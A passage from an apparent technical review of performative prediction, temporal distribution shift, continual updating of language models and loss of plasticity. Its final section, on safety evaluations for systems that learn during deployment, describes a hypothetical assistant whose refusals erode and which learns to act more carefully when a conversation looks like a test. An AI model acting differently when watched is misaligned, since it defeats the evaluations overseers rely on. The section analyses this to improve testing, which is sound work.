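$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \left(\frac{\theta}{2} - 1\right)^2 + 1 + \frac{\theta^2}{4} = \frac{\theta^2}{2} - \theta + 2,$$

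which is lowest at $\theta = 1$.

| Prediction in use | Mean outcome | Variance | Squared bias | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.5625 | 0.0625 | 1.625 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A learner that starts by predicting 1 sees outcomes that average 1.5. On those data, predicting 1.5 would reduce the risk from 1.5 to 1.25. But once the learner uses that prediction, the risk rises to 1.625, and further retraining raises it to 2.

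Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two effects. If $\phi$ is the model now in use, then

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{R_{P_\phi}(\theta)}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{R_{P_\theta}(\theta) - R_{P_\phi}(\theta)}_{\text{steering}}.$$

For a move from 2 to 1, the first term is 3 and the second is −1.5. On current data, the move appears to raise the risk from 2 to 3. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data never give the learner a reason to change the model.

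Most of the methods in earlier sections would therefore detect no problem at the stable point. The outcomes are IID and the oracle drift is zero, so a drift detector would have nothing to detect. Static regret is also close to zero, because it evaluates the comparator on the data that the learner's own predictions produced.

Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the data, every stable point lies within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one. This bound is useful when feedback is weak, but it can be very loose. Suppose the outcome in the example is always one standard deviation above or below its mean, and predictions must lie between 0 and 2. The bound is then about 3.4, which is larger than the whole range of predictions, while the true distance between the two points is 1.

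Steering can also reward exaggerated forecasts. In another of their examples, the chance of an event rises with the forecast. With one choice of their constants, the stable forecast for one group is 75%, and the event then happens 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 83%, although the event then happens only 77% of the time. This forecast has a slightly lower squared error (0.183 versus 0.188) because it pushes the chance further from 50%, which makes the event easier to predict.

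A model that predicts well may also be bad for the people it makes predictions about. Suppose a school gives extra help to students whom its model expects to drop out. In one group, 20% of students drop out with help and 40% without it. If the model predicts that they will all drop out, they get help, and the prediction is wrong for 80% of them. If it predicts that they will all graduate, they get no help, and the prediction is wrong for only 40%. The performatively optimal model under the 0–1 loss therefore makes the second prediction, even though this doubles the dropout rate. A school that wants fewer dropouts should include the number of dropouts in its loss function.

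### What must the learner know or try?

Retraining needs only data from the model in use. To reach the optimum, a learner must also find out how the data would change under other models. The simplest way is to try slightly different predictions. Near the stable point in the example, predicting 1.9 gives a performative risk of 1.905 and predicting 2.1 gives 2.105, so the learner should lower its prediction. However, if outcomes are normally distributed, the learner needs about 1,600 of them under each prediction for that difference to reach two standard errors.

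Local experiments like this can end at a poor solution if the performative risk has several local minima, which can happen even when the loss is convex. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives conditions that rule this out. For some families of distributions, the performative risk is convex no matter how strong the feedback is.

Without such conditions, the learner has to explore more widely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that uses each deployment to assess many models. After deploying $\theta$, the learner can calculate the risk of any other model $\phi$ on the resulting data. The performative risk of $\phi$ differs from this by at most $L\varepsilon\|\theta - \phi\|$, so the learner can reject some models without deploying them. The method still needs many deployments. In ten dimensions, the upper bound on average excess risk after a million deployments is of order 0.3, ignoring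 constants.

A learner that can describe the response mathematically needs far fewer deployments. If it knows that the mean outcome is a linear function of $\theta$, for instance, it can estimate that function from two. The danger is that the description may be wrong. In the example, a learner that assumed a constant variance would put the optimum at 2 however much data it collected.

If predictions affect only the labels, the learner can treat the prediction as an extra input and estimate the chance of each outcome given the person's features and the prediction. It can then choose the best prediction for each person separately. This requires a record of past predictions, and even that may not be enough. If a school has always helped exactly the students with marks below 50, its records don't show how those students would have done without help. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that randomising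 some predictions solves this. Predictions that take only a few values can also be enough under suitable assumptions, because similar people then sometimes receive different predictions.

### How strong is the feedback in real systems?

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, know of no dataset that records how a real population responded to a series of different models. Most experiments add a simulated response to real data. Perdomo and colleagues, for instance, used real credit records but simulated how applicants would change their details to get a loan. Such experiments can test an algorithm but cannot show how strongly real applicants react.

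In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) used an experiment to measure one part of the loop directly: how much a search engine can steer web traffic by rearranging its results. Their browser extension randomly reordered the results, and they analysed tens of thousands of clicks. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, consistently moving the top result down could change its traffic by as much as 66%.

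They also apply this result to a website that they assume gets 80% of its search traffic from Google, with 70% of those visits coming while it is among the top two results. After reducing the 66% by a fifth to be cautious, they estimate that Google could influence $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.66 \approx 30\%$ of the site's search traffic. The experiment shows that rankings strongly affect the click data, but it did not retrain a ranking model on the altered clicks, so it does not show whether the feedback loop stabilizes.

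For traffic, the evidence comes from simulation. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, combined GPS data and road networks from Florence, Milan and Rome with recommendations from leading navigation services. When all drivers followed the recommendations, route diversity fell by up to 14% compared with when none did. The services reduced carbon dioxide emissions when few drivers used them, but this benefit shrank, disappeared or reversed as more did. The strength of feedback therefore depends on a model's share of users, so a small trial may be of little use for predicting the effects of a full launch.

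People in the training data may also respond to predictions differently from everyone else. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove bounds for this case and illustrate them with real data on assigning people to job training. In the worst case, people in the sample respond in ways that make the predictions come true, while the wider population responds in ways that make them false. Rodemann and colleagues also find a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it, although retraining on data that the predictions have already distorted can sometimes improve the guarantees. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes a danger identified in earlier research, that a model's false positive rate rises if people rely too heavily on its predictions and it later trains on the resulting data.

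### Unknown sensitivity and slow responses

The convergence theorem requires an upper limit on the sensitivity, which is hard to obtain because the definition covers every pair of models and the learner sees data only from those it has used. Comparing the data from those models gives only a lower limit, since another model could cause a much larger change. For example, if applicants react to a cut-off score, a tiny change in the cut-off might make many of them change their behaviour at once.

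Measuring changes in parameters is also awkward for neural networks, because networks with different parameters can make the same predictions. People usually react to predictions and never see the parameters, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the distribution depend on the model's predictions. According to the paper, retraining then converges if the loss is suitably convex in the predictions and there is a limit on how strongly people respond to them. This convexity condition is much easier for a neural network to satisfy than convexity in its parameters.

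People also take time to respond. Drivers may adapt to a navigation service within hours, but loan applicants may need years to learn how a new credit model works. In one simple model of delay, only a fraction of people respond in each round and the rest behave as before. If that fraction is 10% in the first example with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, each round of retraining reduces the distance to the stable point by 5% instead of 50%. Reducing the distance to 1% of its original value then takes 90 rounds instead of 7. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution to such delays when the learner has to wait for real data.

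Delay can hide strong feedback too. If the model raises its prediction by 1, the mean outcome moves by only 0.05 in the next round, so a learner that measured the sensitivity after one round would underestimate it by a factor of ten. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$ and the same delay, retraining still diverges, but the distance from the stable point grows by only 2% per round. This slow growth can be mistaken for ordinary gradual drift, and the usual remedy for such drift, frequent retraining, makes it worse. Over ten rounds, the distance grows by 22% if the learner retrains in every round, and by 13% if it retrains only once.

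An experiment can separate the two explanations by deliberately changing some predictions and checking whether the outcomes also change. *Actions Have Consequences* develops such tests, and *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses the same problem for data streams. In lending or education, though, this kind of experiment means giving some people a prediction that differs from the model's best estimate. Kehrenberg and colleagues warn that collecting data by deploying different models could be very expensive or even unethical.

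## How much do real systems lose, and do the remedies work?

Deploying a series of models to see how people respond is expensive. It costs less to measure the harm from changes that would have happened anyway, because a researcher can train a model on the early years of an archive of dated records and test it on the later ones. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) did this for six prediction tasks. As motivation, it cites failures such as Google Flu Trends, which did remarkably well in 2008 but predicted twice the actual incidence of flu in 2013.

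### Training on the past, testing on the future

The tasks use yearbook portraits, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and the titles of scientific preprints. The portrait training data end in 1970, and the test data cover the following decades. The satellite test data cover only the two years after the training period. The table gives percentage scores, first for ERM on held-out data from the training years and then for several methods on later years.

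| Task | ERM, training years | ERM, later years | Fine-tuning | IRM | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from portrait | 98.0 | 79.5 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 84.3 (SWA) |
| Land use from satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 54.1 (ERM) |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 62.2 | 56.5 | 66.4 (EWC) |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 63.4 | 76.2 | 78.0 (CORAL) |
| News category | 79.4 | 70.4 | 69.6 | 70.2 | 71.2 (mixup) |
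| Preprint category | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.3 | 35.8 | 50.4 (EWC) |

The scores for death in hospital are the percent chance that the model rates a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, so guessing would score 50. The other scores are accuracies.

ERM loses 11.5 points on average, or about 15% of its original score. Both figures are below the 20% average drop reported in the paper's abstract. Yao and colleagues chose only datasets on which performance fell substantially, so neither figure estimates what a typical system loses. Accuracy also did not always fall steadily with time. On the portraits, models did better on pictures from the early 1990s than on ones from the early 1980s.

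They compared ERM with twelve other methods. Fine-tuning trains on one period after another, so the most recent data have the most influence. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does the same but slows changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier periods. SWA averages the model's parameters during training, mixup trains on blends of pairs of examples, and CORAL makes the model's internal features similar across environments. The invariant methods and group DRO used overlapping stretches of time as environments.

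Ten of these methods were suitable for all six tasks. Only one, a relative of mixup called LISA, had a higher average score than ERM, and its lead was half a point. IRM averaged 3.3 points below ERM and group DRO 3.6 points below. IRM may have scored poorly because the overlapping periods were too alike. Some of the gains in the table may be due to chance. CORAL's lead in predicting death in hospital is 5 points, but ERM's score there had a standard deviation of 9 points over three training runs.

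Fine-tuning scored 4.4 points higher than ERM on the preprints and 9.8 points lower on the satellite images. Favouring recent data would therefore have helped on one task and hurt on the other. No method in this test saw data from the later years, so the scores measure how well a model performs on later data without updates. Yao and colleagues also ran a version that updates models at each step and tests them on the next few periods, and most of their conclusions stayed the same.

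In later work, Jeong and colleagues refitted the last layer with time-dependent weights, which raised ERM's accuracy on the portraits by about three points. Their best combination, with a method that also guards against forgetting, reached 84.9%, still 13 points below the 98% that ERM scored on the training years. They could not run the other five tasks because they lacked computing power or usable copies of the trained models. On two further problems, forecasting stock volatility and the length of taxi rides, their weights did better than pooling all data, exponential weighting or using only the latest period.

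### Changed inputs or changed rules?

A method that corrects for changed inputs won't help much if the labelling rule has changed. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced WhyShift, a benchmark built from tables of economic and traffic data, to find out which kind of shift is more common. In that data, changes in the labelling rule were the most common, although research has concentrated on changes in the inputs.

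Nearly all of the benchmark's comparisons are between places, however. For example, one model learns from Californian data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000, then makes predictions for Puerto Rico, where the labelling rule differs greatly. Only one of the seven settings examined in detail involves time. In that setting, a model trained on data from 2010 predicts who in New York had public health insurance in 2017, and the change in the inputs mattered more than the change in the labelling rule. The benchmark therefore gives good reason to check which kind of shift has occurred, but little evidence that labelling rules change more than inputs do over time.

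The remedies did no better here than on the archives. Wang and colleagues trained 86,000 model configurations using 22 algorithms. Ensembles of decision trees were competitive in six of the seven settings, but they lost about as much accuracy as other methods on the new data. They did better there probably because they had fitted the original data better. DRO did well in some settings and badly in others. It improved markedly when the researchers tuned it on data from the new distribution, but a learner facing an unknown future doesn't have that data.

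A 2025 revision of the study extended it to 172 pairs of distributions and 45 methods. Robust algorithms were still no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the tuning of its settings had a larger effect than the shape or size of the set of distributions that DRO guards against.

Two other interventions did help. One was to add a missing input. Much of the difference between California and Puerto Rico concerned educated people in jobs that require communication, so the researchers added a measure of each person's English proficiency, which substantially reduced the loss of accuracy for every algorithm. Part of the concept shift was therefore covariate shift in an input the model had lacked. Adding the same input did not help significantly when the model moved from California to South Dakota, so the right input to add depends on the shift.

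The second was to collect new labels where the rule had changed most. Labels for 250 people from the affected group improved accuracy more than labels for 250 people drawn at random from Puerto Rico. This is easy if somebody already knows which group is affected, but identifying the group requires some labels from the new distribution.

Testing models on data from a later period than their training data has become more common for tabular data. TabReD, a benchmark from Yandex Research, has eight datasets from Yandex's production systems and Kaggle competitions, all split by date. The datasets have a median of 261 input variables, compared with 13 to 23 in earlier benchmarks.

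### Does a model's error grow with age?

A single split between early and late years shows little about how fast performance declines. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) measured error as a function of a model's age, the time since it was last trained. They tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets about weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices, and ran 20,000 simulated deployments for each of the 128 combinations.

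1. Pick a random date and train the model on the year before it.
2. Measure its mean squared error on data from around that date.
3. Measure the error again on data from a randomly chosen later time.
4. Divide the second error by the first.

They report that performance declined as the models aged in 91% of the combinations. Some models got worse gradually, while others were accurate for a year and then failed abruptly. In some cases the median error stayed low but errors varied more between deployments, so the median alone would not have shown the risk.

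The 91% is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify how large an increase counts as a decline. It also doesn't compare each old model with a new one trained just before the test. Without that comparison, a higher ratio may only mean that prediction has become harder for every model. In the earlier simulation with growing noise, the ratio would be about 23, even though retraining would not have helped.

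Vela and colleagues found that one model can stay accurate while another deteriorates on the same data, which shows that some models are more sensitive to drift than others. They argue that ageing is therefore a separate phenomenon that drift in the data cannot fully explain, but this does not follow. If the data were IID, a model's expected error could not depend on its age. If the data were stationary but dependent, expected error could change with age only while the test data still depended on the training data.

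This can happen with share prices, for example. A random forest predicts averages of labels from its training data, so it can never forecast a price above the highest in that data. If a share traded between 80 and 100 during training and later rises to 130, every forecast at that price is at least 30 too low. A linear model with the latest price as an input can follow the rise. The researchers excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the variable they were predicting, but that would not have excluded slow growth of this sort.

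A neural network trained on three months of weather data had larger seasonal peaks in its error than one trained on a full year. The most recent data may be the most relevant when the distribution drifts slowly, but a three-month window leaves out most of the seasons.

More recently, *Dyport* tested models that propose biomedical hypotheses, using training data up to 2015 and test data from each year from 2016 to 2022. Here too, every model's performance gradually fell as the test year got later.

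### Updating a language model every month

Language models have the same problem on a larger scale, because their training text stops at some date and retraining them is expensive. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to keep a model up to date, using 114 successive crawls of the web from May 2013 to July 2024. Its main models had three billion parameters and processed 440 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in total. The first crawl supplied 110 billion, and each of the 113 later training rounds used about 2.9 billion.

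The alternative was to train a new model from scratch roughly every two years, on all the crawls available at that point. The seven models processed 1.16 trillion tokens in total, 2.6 times as many as the model that kept training.

The simplest form of updating trains only on the newest crawl. *Replay* mixes in older text, here in equal parts with the new. A further refinement makes the training steps smaller from one month to the next. The table shows how far each method's *perplexity* is, in percent, above or below that of the final retrained model, from July 2024. Perplexity is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the text that comes next. The figures are averages over the whole period, calculated from the logarithms in the paper.

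| Method | Older web pages | Current web pages | PyTorch manuals | NumPy manuals | Mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest crawl only | +8.5 | −1.1 | −0.2 | +7.3 | +3.0 |
| Half replay | +0.7 | +0.7 | +3.3 | +3.9 | −0.8 |
| Half replay, shrinking steps | −0.2 | +1.6 | +7.3 | +4.0 | −1.9 |
| EWC | +5.7 | +1.1 | +7.1 | +6.8 | +0.4 |
| Retraining every two years | −0.3 | +3.8 | +5.9 | +0.8 | −2.8 |

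The last three columns compare each model with documents from about the time of its latest training data.

For current web pages, no method beat simply training on the newest crawl. This made the model worse at predicting older pages, but replaying older data removed nearly all of that loss. Replay also helped with mathematics and the manuals of NumPy, a programming library from 1995, because much of the relevant text is in older crawls. It made predictions worse for PyTorch, a library released in 2016, because part of the training used pages from before PyTorch existed. No single replay rate suits every subject, so Li and colleagues suggest choosing the rate adaptively.

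With half replay and shrinking steps, the updated model matched the retrained models on older pages and did better on current ones, using well under half the total compute. Part of its advantage on current pages comes from being updated every month, while the latest retrained model could be almost two years old. It also benefited from training on 440 billion tokens, twice as many as the final retrained model. When the researchers limited it to 220 billion, it did worse than the retrained models on both older and current pages.

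The 2.6-fold saving applies to keeping a model current over eleven years. For someone who needs only one model today, training a new one on 220 billion tokens takes less compute than repeating the entire sequence of updates. If they already have a model, the next monthly update takes only about one seventy-fifth as much compute as training that new one. Replay also requires keeping the old data, and these comparisons don't include storage.

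Retraining kept some advantages. Its final model scored 50.6% on a set of 22 general tasks, compared with 50.1% for half replay alone and 49.3% for half replay with shrinking steps. Li and colleagues found no method that beat retraining on every test. Their tests over time use only perplexity, so they don't measure how often an out-of-date model gives users wrong answers.

The same experiments give a rough estimate of how much language models lose as their training data ages. Averaged over all months after its latest crawl, the model trained only on new text had a perplexity on web pages 15.6% above the reference model's. The gap was 10.4% for news and 6.1% for Wikipedia. Outdated facts explain only part of this. For predicting proper names on Wikipedia, the gap was 7.5% in passages that had changed and 5.8% in unchanged ones. The earliest versions were also trained on less text than the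 reference model, so the gaps overstate the effect of ageing.

A model's predictions for a given month of Wikipedia often kept improving for years after it trained on that month's crawl, even without replay, because later crawls still contained the same facts. *Retrieval* is an alternative to updating the model, in which the system looks up recent documents and adds them to the model's input. Li and colleagues did not test it, so their results don't show how much of the gap it could close.

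### When networks stop learning

Updating works only if the network can keep learning. *Loss of plasticity* is the gradual decline of this ability. A network with this problem has trained on many earlier tasks and learns a new one less well than a fresh network would. This differs from forgetting, in which learning something new damages what the network had already learned.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the effect with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and with problems in which an agent learns by trial and error. Standard methods gradually got worse at learning until they did no better than a shallow network, and this happened with many variations of the network and the learning algorithm. An earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), describes the ImageNet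 experiment as a sequence of thousands of tasks.

A network can get stuck when its units stop learning. A common type of unit outputs its weighted input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unit computes $\max(0, x - 2)$ and every input lies between 0 and 1. Its output is always 0, and a small change in its weights leaves it at 0, so the gradient is 0 too. Gradient descent will therefore never change this unit, even if it could be useful for a new task. Units can also become copies of each other. If two units have the same incoming and outgoing weights, they receive the same gradients and stay identical, so together they can do no more than one unit.

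*Continual backpropagation*, the remedy that Dohare's group proposed, combines ordinary gradient descent with a continual search for units to replace.

1. Update all the weights by gradient descent.
2. Estimate each unit's usefulness by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights.
3. Give new random weights to a few of the least useful units.

The stuck unit above has a usefulness of zero, so it would be among the first removed. The right measure of usefulness depends on the type of unit. For units whose output levels off at −1 and 1, *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) changes the formula to favour units that are far from those limits and so can still change.

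*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) tested whether a network can recover. The network trained by ordinary gradient descent for the first half of five million samples, and its loss rose while its units became more alike. Both trends reversed when training switched to continual backpropagation for the second half. Normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, can help prevent the problem but cannot separate units that are already exact copies. Random noise can separate them because it affects each copy differently.

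*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep networks made only of linear units do not lose plasticity. The problem therefore comes from the nonlinear units that let a network represent complicated rules, and a linear regression that keeps updating should not have it. Measures against forgetting, such as EWC, do not prevent the loss. *NeuMoSync* (2026) reports that networks trained with EWC lose a significant amount of plasticity.

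A cheaper remedy than replacing units is to keep the weights $\theta$ near their random starting values $\theta_0$, by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\ell(\theta, z) + \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2.$$

*Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) tested this on a collection of small photographs that arrived in two parts, 70% and then 30%. The penalty sped up training from scratch, and sped up continued training more. A wide range of values for $\lambda$ gave similar results. The experiment had only two stages, so it provides little evidence about streams of thousands of tasks. A newer proposal, *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), controls how often each unit is active.

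It is unclear how much loss of plasticity matters for large language models. In the experiments with web crawls, the model that trained only on new text was still 1.1% better than the reference on current pages, averaged over the whole sequence. Severe loss of plasticity would probably have lowered that figure noticeably, although an average can hide a decline in the last rounds. The web also changes much less from month to month than a sequence of unrelated tasks does. Training from scratch avoids the problem, which is one reason to do it occasionally.

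### How long does a test result last?

A test measures one model on one distribution at one date. Let $f_s$ be the model at the time of the test, $s$, and $f_t$ the model in use at a later time $t$. The change in risk has two parts:

$$R_t(f_t) - R_s(f_s) = \underbrace{R_t(f_t) - R_t(f_s)}_{\text{the model has changed}} + \underbrace{R_t(f_s) - R_s(f_s)}_{\text{the data have changed}}.$$

If the model stays fixed, the first part is zero. Nearly all the losses in the first table belong to the second part, because the models stayed fixed over the years. If the system learns from its users, both parts can be large.

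This matters especially for safety tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant that passes its tests and then learns from every conversation. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of them have legitimate reasons. If the assistant learns to satisfy its users, it may gradually refuse less often, without anyone attacking it. It may also learn about software vulnerabilities from security researchers, or learn to be more careful when a conversation looks like a test.

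Forgetting adds another risk, because later updates change the same weights that make a model refuse harmful requests. Retrieval is easier to correct, because an operator can delete a harmful document, while nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative treats tests of a fixed model as valid until its next update, but they can go out of date sooner if users change. Suppose an assistant complies with 1% of harmful requests when it is tested, and users then discover new phrasings that raise the figure to 3%. The test result no longer holds, even though the model's weights are the same. If the assistant also learns from those users and the figure reaches 5%, half of the four-point increase comes from learning.

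One proposal is to limit how far a model may move from the version that passed testing, and to retest it if it exceeds the limit. It is hard to choose a measure of distance, because a small change in weights can cause a large change in behaviour. Other proposals are to log what the model learns, to keep the parts responsible for safety separate from those that learn, and to monitor the system continuously. Frequent testing is a problem because a system that learns from every interaction also learns from the tests. Researchers could instead check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal are still intact, but current methods for finding these mechanisms assume a fixed model.

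A test result could have an expiry date if there were a known limit on how fast a system's behavior can change. Suppose an assistant complies with 1% of 1,600 harmful test requests, which gives a margin of error of about half a percentage point, and the highest acceptable rate is 3%. If the true rate can rise by at most 0.01 percentage points a day, the result is valid for $(3 - 1 - 0.5)/0.01 = 150$ days. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that continual learning has not yet reached frontier models at scale, and that no mature method exists for bounding the drift of a system that learns. Without such a bound, a single bad update could raise the rate to the 3% limit within a day.
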